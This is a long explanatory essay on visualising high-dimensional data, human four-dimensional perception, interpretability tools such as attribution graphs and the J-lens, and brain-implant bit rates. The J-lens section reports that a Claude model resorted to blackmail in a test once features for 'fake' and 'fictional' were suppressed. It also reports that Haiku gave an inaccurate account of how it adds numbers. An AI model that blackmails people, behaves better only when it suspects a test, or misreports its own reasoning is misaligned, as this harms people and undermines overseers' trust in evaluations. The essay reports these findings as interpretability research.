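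The number of original dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, and k grows slowly with the number of points. To cover every dataset of a million points, the guarantee needs about 11,800 dimensions, far more than a screen can show. For 1,000 points the guarantee has no practical value, because any 1,000 points fit into 999 dimensions with no error. The circles show that a page must fail for equidistant points, but the lemma doesn't prove that a particular dataset needs thousands of dimensions, since points that happen to lie on a flat sheet need only two.

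### The dispute in cell biology

Biologists have argued about these maps for years because they rely on them heavily. Instruments can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, so each cell is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers use t-SNE or UMAP pictures to judge which cells belong to the same type, and sometimes how one type develops into another.

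Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared such pictures with the data behind them. They cite the lemma as showing that 10,000 cells would need at least 1,842 dimensions to keep the error within 20%, though it is safer to read this as a number that would be enough. Their measurements are stronger evidence. They listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data and its 30 nearest on the map. On average, more than 70% of the cells on the two lists combined appeared on only one of them, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30.

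The maps also distorted larger-scale relationships. Chari and Pachter ranked the cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the maps had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the full data. In data from one set of mouse embryos, they found more than 2.5 million small groups of equidistant cells. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but the map scattered both kinds in the same way. Flattening increased the ratio of the largest distance in a group to the smallest by a factor of between 4 and 200.

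Errors like these can change a scientist's conclusion. Chari and Pachter used two different programs to merge two sets of pancreas cells. Both programs had mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, but on the UMAP pictures one seemed to have worked and the other seemed to have failed.

Tara Chari and Lior Pachter wrote a program called Picasso, which forces data into any chosen outline, such as an elephant, to argue that the shapes on t-SNE and UMAP maps of cell data are arbitrary. On two measures of how well a map preserves distances between and within cell types, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

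In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) repeated this comparison and got the same scores, but disputed the conclusion drawn from them. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They instead tested how well a cell's type could be predicted from its ten nearest neighbours on the map. The predictions were correct more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time with PCA or the elephant. Because the cell types could themselves be a product of earlier clustering, they repeated the test on simulated cells whose types they knew, and reached the same conclusion.

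They too found that, with every method, fewer than four of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the full data were among its ten nearest on the map. A t-SNE map will therefore usually place a nerve cell among cells of the right type, but its neighbours on the map will mostly not be the cells that resemble it most.

The measurements directly conflict on one point. Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours on the map predict its type consistently less well than its neighbours in higher dimensions, whereas Lause and colleagues found that they predict it as well or better. The two teams used partly different data and different numbers of neighbours, which may explain the difference. Both say that the maps distort distances and that nobody should take measurements from them, but they disagree about using the maps to explore data. Chari and Pachter call this "counter-productive", while Lause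 and colleagues recommend it as long as researchers check whatever they find against the full data.

Lause and colleagues make the stronger case about exploration, because a map that gets the cell type right nine times in ten is a good place to start looking. But they could score the maps because biologists had already named the cell types. A machine-only concept in a neural network has no such label, so a researcher who sees an unfamiliar cluster of features can't tell from the map whether it is a discovery or an artefact.

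### Training people to see a fourth dimension

If people could learn to see in more than three dimensions, a map would not have to compress the data as much. The fourth dimension in these experiments is one more direction at right angles to the other three. If two points are 3 units apart in ordinary space and 4 units apart in the fourth dimension, their true distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, but a person who ignores the fourth dimension will answer 3.

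*Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reviews an experiment in which four adults judged distances and angles in four-dimensional figures. The participants saw each figure as a series of three-dimensional slices as it passed through their space, much as a ball passing through a sheet of paper meets it in a circle that grows and then shrinks. Nobody told them whether their answers were right. The true values accounted for between 29% and 81% of the variation in the answers, depending on the person and the condition.

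This result is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the four dimensions are ordinary ones. If all four contribute equally and independently to the squared distance, a person who perceived three perfectly and ignored the fourth would still account for 75% of the variation. The experimenters found, though, that people's answers also drew on the fourth dimension.

*Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (Aflalo and Graziano, 2008) provides a benchmark for how well people can learn to reason in four dimensions. Five adults practised at home for several weeks on computer-generated mazes with three bends. One bend went left or right, one up or down, and one "hot" or "cold", the names for the two directions along the fourth dimension. At the end of each maze, the player pointed back to the start and then saw the error. Random pointing would be off by 90° on average. A simulated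 player with perfect three-dimensional ability but no ability in the fourth dimension would be off by 28°. If that simulated player were also as imprecise in three dimensions as a real player, it would be off by 38°.

One participant began with an average error of 97°, improved within about 20 mazes, and then stayed near 46° for more than a hundred mazes. Three-dimensional skill alone could have explained the improvement up to that point. Ogmen and colleagues report that performance improved again after about 160 mazes, and that the participants eventually beat both simulated players.

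The psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang objected that players could solve the mazes without a four-dimensional mental picture, for instance by keeping track of numbers. She also pointed out that lengths and angles are one- and two-dimensional properties, even in a four-dimensional figure. So she asked three adults to judge the four-dimensional equivalent of volume. Their answers rose and fell with the true values, but other researchers doubt whether even this task requires a four-dimensional representation.

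*Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested perception more directly. Participants in a virtual-reality headset saw two moving wire-frame shapes and had up to three seconds to say which one kept its shape as it turned. The shapes were either both cubes or both hypercubes, the four-dimensional equivalent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would score 50%.

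| Direction in which the other shape was distorted | Cubes | Hypercubes |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways, fixed view | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| In and out, fixed view | 67.1 | 52.5 |
| Up and down, fixed view | 61.8 | 71.8 |
| In and out, free head movement | 97.0 | 89.2 |
| Up and down, free head movement | 96.6 | 92.3 |

He and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between cubes and hypercubes, but with usable data from only five participants, they could easily have missed one. When participants could move their heads, they were less accurate with hypercubes and their reaction times differed significantly. Participants may also have noticed the distortion without reconstructing a four-dimensional shape. He and colleagues call the result "3 1/2 D perception" because they have no evidence that anyone experienced the hypercube as a whole.

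These experiments suggest that some people can learn to use a fourth dimension for particular tasks, but they involved very few people, and several of the tasks could be done using shortcuts. Even if people could learn to use a fourth dimension fully, it would do little for maps of neural networks. By the volume argument, when 1,000 equidistant points are drawn in four dimensions, the largest distance between them is still at least 4.6 times the smallest, compared with at least 9 times in three dimensions. The participants also only had to handle a corridor or one or two shapes at a time, which is much easier than keeping track of thousands of unlabelled points.

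### Which questions a flat map can answer

A flat map is most useful for questions about neighbourhoods, such as which features resemble one about honey, or whether a group of activations contains something unexpected. The answers it suggests still need checking. Once someone has chosen a point to examine, a computer can list its true nearest neighbours from the full activations almost instantly, so there is no reason to rely on the map for them.

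Answering questions about global distance requires the full high-dimensional data. If food appears closer to animals than to machines on a t-SNE map, the network may or may not represent them that way, and another run with different settings could reverse the order. The same is true of cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters.

A map also can't show how a computation runs. Carter and colleagues point out that similar features appear in unrelated places on the atlases of different layers, so a reader can't follow a feature from one layer to the next. Their atlases also don't show how a network combines simple features into new ones. A map might put features for rain and umbrellas side by side, but it would look the same whether one feature activates the other, both respond to the word "wet", or neither affects the output. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to trace what each feature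 contributes to the next and draw a diagram of the computation.

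## Interactive layers: reading a language model through attribution graphs

Engineers understand computers through abstraction layers, each a small set of operations that people can rely on without knowing how they work. A laptop's processor contains billions of transistors, which are tiny switches. Four transistors can make a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only if both its inputs are 1. A few gates make a circuit that adds two binary digits, and a row of these circuits adds two long numbers. A programmer can write a + b without knowing any of this.

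Abstraction layers work in chips because designers decide what may pass between the parts and test that nothing else does. Nobody does this for a neural network, which may not divide into parts that a person could consider separately.

Such parts are hard to find from outside, even in a chip that has them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated a 1970s processor running three video games and disabled its transistors one by one. Some transistors were essential only for Donkey Kong, even though they belonged to simple general-purpose circuits, because the other games didn't depend on those circuits in the same way.

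Also in 2017, Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen proposed in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* that interfaces should give people new elements to think with, as numerals once did, instead of just doing jobs for them. One of their examples is a typeface design tool built on a neural network that represents each font as a list of numbers. Carter and Nielsen subtract the average list for ordinary fonts from the average for bold ones, and adding the difference to any font's list makes that font bolder. Besides thickening the strokes, the tool tends to preserve the enclosed space in a letter such as A. A user who experiments with it can learn this rule and apply it without the tool.

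### Building a graph for one prompt

Anthropic's attribution graphs are meant to provide elements of this kind for language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to make the graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Carter co-wrote both papers.

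Because the network's own units respond to many unrelated things, the researchers first train a more readable substitute. It has up to 30 million features, which learn to reproduce the outputs of the network's layers with only a few active at once. In the largest version for Haiku, an average of 235 features are active on each token. The researchers call the network with these features in place of its original units a replacement model. The best replacement model for a smaller test network predicted the same next token as the original in half of the cases tested. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or easily.

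The replacement model is right only half the time, which makes it an unreliable guide to the original, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt they study. They add an "error node" wherever the features fail to reproduce the network's activations, to make up the difference. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from one token to another. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

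The features become the nodes of a graph, and the arrow from one feature to another has the strength

contribution = activation of the first feature × weight between the two.

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 3. If a "state" feature and an error node each contribute 0.5, the total input to "Texas" is 4. The "Dallas" feature supplies 75% of that input, and the 12.5% from the error node is unexplained.

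Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the nodes that matter least to the output. They measure a node's influence by adding up all the paths from it to the output. If Dallas supplies 75% of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin", the path through Texas carries 0.75 × 0.4, or 30%. With all the direct shares in a table A, the influence along paths of every length is

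B = A + A² + A³ + …,

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on.

Ameisen and colleagues show how different amounts of pruning affect one graph, for a prompt where the model completes an acronym. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the remaining graph accounts for. Removed nodes and error nodes both lower this score.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
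|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Even a graph reduced to 27 nodes has far more than anyone can hold in working memory, and it leaves over 40% of those inputs unexplained. Many pruned graphs are much bigger, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers explore them in an interactive viewer, where clicking on a feature shows its details.

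The researchers make the last big reduction by hand, grouping related features into "supernodes". For instance, three features in another acronym prompt respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers treat the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

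### From Dallas to Austin

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

The prompt has about ten tokens, so at the average rate more than 2,000 features would be active on it. Lindsey and colleagues computed the graph, pruned it, and labelled each remaining feature by looking at passages of text that activate it. They then grouped the features into supernodes with names such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both activate "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", alongside the two-step route.

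The researchers chunk when they label the features and again when they group them. Both steps replace many details with a name that already means something to the reader, which is why the diagram is so much easier to follow than the rules with invented concepts that Lage and colleagues tested. Like other chunks, these can hide details that matter. One of the features in the "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in Texas. That makes no difference here, but it might in a question about courts, so the researchers can't reuse the group for every prompt without checking it.

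So far the diagram describes only the replacement model. To test whether Haiku itself works this way, the researchers changed its activations while it was answering. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

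They then took features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A person with the diagram could have predicted this, which meets the test of understanding that Chen and colleagues took from Woodward. The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the diagram to fit the results. But some replacements that weren't US states needed stronger activation, perhaps because they fitted less naturally into the mechanism.

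Other researchers have found much the same two-step route in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, according to *ADAG* (2026). Anthropic released its tools in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and anyone can now explore graphs of open models on the website Neuronpedia.

### Does the network have modules?

The swap of Texas for California suggests that Haiku has some parts that people can consider separately. Lindsey and colleagues found a clearer case when they asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could change the operation, the word or the language without changing the other two. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a suitable opposite of "hot" in all three languages.

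These parts are much less tidy than the modules of a chip. Changing "opposite" to "synonym" took an activation about six times the normal strength. Nearly every prompt the researchers studied involved several mechanisms working in parallel, only some of which were fairly independent of one another. A feature in an early layer can also affect the output directly, skipping the layers in between. Researchers can't assume without further testing that a supernode will behave the same way in a new prompt, as an engineer can with a NAND gate in a new program.

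### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition shows why it isn't enough to ask a model how it reached an answer. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had worked out that 36 + 59 = 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

The graph instead shows two separate groups of features. One estimates the size of the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features active in the conversation where Haiku gave its schoolbook account, so it hadn't switched methods. They think Haiku learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately.

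Interventions support the graph, though not perfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column and kept the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

The same "6 plus 9" feature also helps Haiku with tasks that don't look like addition. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the publication year, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year became 1998, which confirmed a prediction they had drawn from the graph for one sum.

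Much of this success came from plotting each feature on a 100-by-100 grid, with one square for each sum from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. The researchers marked the squares where the feature was active. A diagonal stripe means the feature depends on the size of the total, and a regular pattern of dots means it depends on the last digits. The grids also exposed mistakes. The researchers had concluded from ordinary passages of text that the "6 plus 9" feature represented any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features about subjects like refusing a request, where nobody can draw a grid of every case.

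### What the graphs leave out

These are some of the best examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, so somebody else might get quite a different figure.

Reading attribution graphs is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that understanding them takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph usually explains a single token of the answer. At three hours per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about a year and a half of full-time work. Most tokens wouldn't need a graph, but someone would have to choose which ones to examine.

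Error nodes are a more basic problem. They affect other nodes, but nothing in the graph leads into them, so a researcher who traces a path back to one has to stop there. In the largest version for Haiku, the features failed to reproduce about 22% of the variation in the outputs they were imitating. The gap is larger for unusual text. When the researchers used scrambled words with random capitals to ask for malicious software, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the request had led to a refusal.

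Ameisen and colleagues also copy the attention patterns without explaining them. Suppose someone asks Haiku when the Second World War ended and offers the choices (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph shows that Haiku answers B because a feature marks B as the correct answer, but it doesn't help explain how Haiku picked out 1945, because that choice happens in the attention patterns.

Inactive features can also help explain a model's answer, but a standard attribution graph includes only active ones. Haiku, for example, has features that make it say it can't answer a question. These are on by default, but other features suppress them when the question mentions a famous person such as Michael Jordan. To explain why Haiku answered, we need to know what switched the "can't answer" features off. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing questions about Jordan with questions about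 an invented person, Michael Batkin, but this method works only when someone already has an idea of what to compare.

### Reading words from a model's activations

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces a faster method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It looks for what a model could say later and produces lists of words, without the arrows of an attribution graph.

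They measure how a tiny change in an activation at one layer changes the final layer's activations, both at the current token and at later ones. Then they average these effects over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in final activation ÷ change in activation at this layer).

Averaging removes what is peculiar to any one text, so J describes which tokens an activation generally makes the model more likely to produce. To read a new activation h, the method multiplies it by J and applies the network's usual last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form the list. If moving an activation in some direction usually makes "spider" more likely later on, "spider" will appear near the top of the list whenever an activation lies far along that direction.

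In an example similar to the one about Dallas, Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Partway through the layers, "spider" appears in the list, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", Claude answered "6". Similarly, replacing the "France" pattern with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

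These patterns hold only a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the activity in the network. Without them, Claude still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages about as well as before, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero. The lists are short enough to read and seem to include much of what matters for Claude's deliberate reasoning, but they reveal little about its other processing. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish text, it said that the language was French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

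In a test where an earlier Claude model had sometimes resorted to blackmail, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the normal test, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to these words. They learned something useful about what the test measures that nobody could have learned just by reading Claude's replies.

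Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, and the basic version detects only concepts that have a token of their own, though extensions can handle some phrases. A machine-only concept has no word, so the lens would either miss it or show words for related, more familiar ideas. A list of words also shows less than a graph about how one idea leads to another, so researchers have to find that out by making swaps.

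### When a model writes the explanation

Other researchers keep the graphs and have language models do the slow work of interpreting them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a model take a prompt such as the one about Dallas and write four or five others with the same structure but different content, to help work out what each feature responds to. *ADAG* presents a program that computes the graphs for a set of questions about state capitals, sorts the features into 64 groups, and describes what activates each group and what the group promotes.

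Such descriptions are hard to grade because nobody knows the right answer for a real model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) therefore tests AI agents mainly on 84 mechanisms in small, partly artificial networks. An agent has to state each component's role and identify the task the whole mechanism performs.

Some methods skip the graph and turn an activation directly into ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Their oracles matched or beat the best specialised methods on tests of finding hidden properties of models. A user can ask an oracle anything, but may have trouble telling when to believe the answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the confidence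 an oracle states doesn't reflect the signs of uncertainty in its own activations, a problem already known from other language models.

In a natural language autoencoder, one model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in English, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The difference between the original and the reconstruction serves as a test of the description, and training rewards the pair for keeping it small. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied this method to three Claude models, the descriptions were readable and informative but also contained false claims about the text the model had been given. Further training didn't make these claims less frequent.

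Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this kind of test can't establish that a description is true. Suppose the verbaliser describes every activation about Dallas as "a passage about Ohio", and the reconstructor has learned to turn "Ohio" back into the activation for Dallas. The reconstruction is perfect even though the description is false, because the words only need to identify the activation, not describe it accurately. A reader who finds the description clear and plausible has no way to notice that it is wrong.

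Interventions can catch such errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, counts something as a mechanistic explanation only if it correctly predicts new examples and researchers can test it by intervening. A written rationale alone doesn't qualify. To test the description above, someone could change "Ohio" to "Oregon", reconstruct the activation and replace the original with it in the model. If the words in the description have their ordinary meanings, the model should now behave as if it had read about Oregon. If "Ohio" was just a private code for Dallas, it probably wouldn't. Each claim would need a separate test, since one sentence can mix true claims with false ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also judges explanations claim by claim.

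I think this reply succeeds against descriptions that are simply wrong, but it doesn't make a readable summary complete.

Interventions also have weaknesses. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported the layer where the change had the largest effect, which is a lenient test. Their graphs ranked the influence of one feature on another fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 between predicted and measured effects. But when they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the differences between the two models' responses grew quickly over the following layers. The Donkey Kong transistors also show that a part can be necessary for a behaviour without representing it.

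### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Interventions test whether an explanation is true of the model, but not whether it helps a reader. Researchers measure that by asking people to predict what a model will do, with and without the explanation. They call this simulatability. Ameisen and colleagues used language models to help score individual features, but left readers to judge whether the supernodes made sense.

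Controlled tests with people have mostly used simpler explanations than attribution graphs, and the results have been disappointing. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared five ways of explaining programs that classify text or tables of data. The explanations clearly improved people's predictions of the programs' outputs in very few cases, and people's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped.

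*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, found that people who are better at predicting a model's output aren't always better at catching its mistakes. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Those who could see a formula with only two factors were better at predicting its output. But people who could see the formula's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

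Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use another model as the reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another and calculates

benefit = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them.

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 78% with them, the benefit is eight percentage points. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) similarly asked a language model to predict another model's answers to altered questions. Showing the predictor only the most influential sentence in a passage helped more than showing it that sentence with a list of influential words. Having a model rewrite the explanation in more fluent prose didn't necessarily help.

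This agrees with what Hase and Bansal found about people's ratings, but a language model is a doubtful stand-in for a person. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its subtitle that "LLM simulators can bypass explanations", so a model may predict well without using the explanation. A language model can also take in a graph with 236 nodes as easily as a short paragraph, whereas people need the interface because they can't.

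## How much information brain implants carry today

People explore an attribution graph by looking at it and clicking on it. A brain-computer interface (BCI) could in principle replace the eyes by stimulating the brain, or the hand by reading signals from it. Most people who have the fastest implants are severely paralysed, and for them a BCI restores the ability to use a mouse, type or speak. Whether a BCI could also help people understand AI systems depends partly on its information rate, the number of bits it conveys per second.

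### From a spike to a cursor or a word

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which an electrode very close to a neuron can detect. The implant made by Neuralink, whose founder Elon Musk hopes people will one day merge with AI, has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Neurons there still respond when a paralysed person tries to move, even if their signals never reach the muscles.

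*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the later steps for a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. The system measures the voltage on each electrode 30,000 times a second. Every 20 milliseconds, it counts the spikes on each electrode and calculates the signal's strength, which gives 512 numbers. When he tries to speak, a neural network turns these numbers into probabilities for the 39 sounds of American English. Language models then find the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000. If the sounds fit "ice cream" and "I scream" equally well, the models can use the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

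To move a cursor, he imagines moving his right hand, and a separate decoder converts the signals into a speed and direction. Engineers can assign imagined movements to other controls too. In Tom's Hardware's *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6*, the participant presses the square button on a PlayStation controller by thinking about tapping a ring finger. All these decoders respond to movements that people attempt or imagine, and they don't extract ideas that a person hasn't tried to express.

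Very little of what the electrodes record ends up on the screen. In the speech system, they produce about 7.7 million voltage measurements every second. The software reduces these to 25,600 numbers, which it turns into slightly less than one word.

### Scoring a cursor in bits

Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, tested cursors on a grid of 36 squares. The computer marked one square at random, and the participant had to move the cursor there and select it. The score, called the achieved bitrate, is

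achieved bitrate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ time,

where N is the number of squares. On an on-screen keyboard one key would have to be backspace, which leaves N − 1 for writing. The logarithm is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single out one of those. Every wrong selection cancels a correct one, because the person would have to spend a selection on deleting it.

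With 36 squares, each net correct selection is worth log₂ 35, or 5.13 bits. Someone who makes 30 correct selections and three wrong ones in 15 seconds has a net rate of 1.8 selections per second, or 9.2 bits per second. The three participants in 2017 averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second.

In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second. CHIP.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that participant P15 set it, and that three participants beat the company's previous record of 10.39. P15's score is about three times the best average from 2017, but comparing one person's best run with another's average exaggerates the progress. Neuralink says the score exceeds what most able-bodied people can do. According to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat, nobody has independently verified this comparison, and the company published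 its results as a technical update, not in a peer-reviewed journal.

The score also depends on the size of the grid, which neither article gives for Neuralink. A score of 11.32 bits per second would take 2.2 net correct selections a second on a 6 × 6 grid, about 1.5 on a 14 × 14 grid and just under 1.2 on a 30 × 30 grid.

A finer grid can change which device scores higher, though it isn't an unfair advantage, because smaller squares are harder to hit. Card and colleagues had their participant use two grids of about the same overall size, with the implant and with an eye tracker that followed his gaze. On the 6 × 6 grid, he scored 1.67 bits per second with the implant and 2.59 with the eye tracker. On the 14 × 14 grid, he scored 2.90 with the implant and 0.80 with the eye tracker.

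### Mice and headbands

Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) says that able-bodied people typically reach 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, which would put P15 ahead of them. Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, measured only 5.17 for a mouse, in tests on 48 people. This doesn't mean that P15 is more than twice as fast as a mouse user. Pino and colleagues used a different measure, in which each selection is worth

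log₂(distance to the target ÷ width of the target + 1)

bits, however many targets there are. A target 1 cm wide and 15 cm away is worth 4 bits, and a person who selects it in 0.8 seconds scores 5 bits per second. In place of the target's actual width, they used a width based on how widely the person's clicks were scattered.

Their results are more useful for comparing the mouse with the other device they tested, a headband called Brainfingers that needs no surgery. The same 48 people scored 0.43 bits per second with the headband, a twelfth of their rate with the mouse. They had trained with it for only about an hour, but all were experienced computer users. Although Pino and colleagues call the headband a BCI, it mainly detects muscle activity and eye movements. Participants clicked by tensing their jaws, and moved the pointer up and down by tensing and relaxing their foreheads.

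Devices that detect brain activity through the scalp pick up weak, noisy signals. Pino and colleagues cite pointing tests in which two such devices scored about 0.12 and 0.18 bits per second, and a third, which uses the brain's responses to visual signals, scored 0.82.

Meta is trying a more sensitive method, magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head. Meta trained a typing decoder on about 22,000 sentences typed by nine volunteers, who each spent ten hours in the scanner. Because these volunteers could type, the decoder might not work as well for people who can only attempt to.

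### Making a decoder last

A record speed is of little use if the decoder stops working well after a few days. The signals change as electrodes shift and the person's physical state varies. According to CHIP.pl, Neuralink's participants used to spend an average of 55 minutes a week recalibrating their decoders.

Neuralink's participants have used their implants for more than 50,000 hours in total, over 9,000 of them by the first participant, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. To reduce the need for calibration, the company trained networks to find recurring patterns in old recordings that weren't labelled with what the person was trying to do at each moment. It then built decoders on the networks' more stable output. For some people, calibration fell from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. In one experiment, a decoder still worked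 about 20 months after its calibration.

Neuralink seems to have trained a separate network on each person's recordings, rather than one decoder on all 50,000 hours. Networks trained on several people's data haven't yet improved live control. In one test, though, the company moved a network from one participant to another with 99% of its weights unchanged, and it performed better than the second person's existing decoder. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) provides peer-reviewed evidence that pooling data from different subjects can help. It describes a model trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people, which improved results on eight decoding tasks.

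Neuralink also demonstrated a cursor that jumps straight to the target the decoder predicts, which could save the time users spend steering it across the screen. It is one of the few features that don't imitate a mouse. All of this evidence comes from a small group of people. Tesla North counted 21 participants in January 2026, and NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports seven in the British study.

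### Converting words into bits

Researchers usually give the speed of speech implants in words per minute. To compare these implants with ones that control cursors, one can convert words to bits using a common estimate, based on Claude Shannon's work, that English carries about one bit per character. The figure is this small because readers can often guess the next letter. At five characters per word, 62 words a minute is 310 characters a minute, or about 5 bits per second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits, and the same speech would come to about 25 bits per second. The bit rate calculated for speech can therefore differ almost fivefold, depending on how predictable the letters are assumed to be.

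*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists two results that appeared in the same issue of *Nature* in 2023 and puts natural conversation at 160 words a minute. Neuralink claims 75 words a minute for one participant in the first week of use, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). The table converts these figures at one bit per character, without subtracting for errors.

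| Speech implant | Words per minute | Bits per second | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, vocabulary of 125,000 words | 62 | 5.2 | About 24% |
| 2023, vocabulary of 1,024 words | 78 | 6.5 | About 25% |
| 2026, home use (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 4.7 | Under 1% to 3.5% on prompted sentences |
| 2026, Neuralink's claim | 75 | 6.3 | 5.8% |

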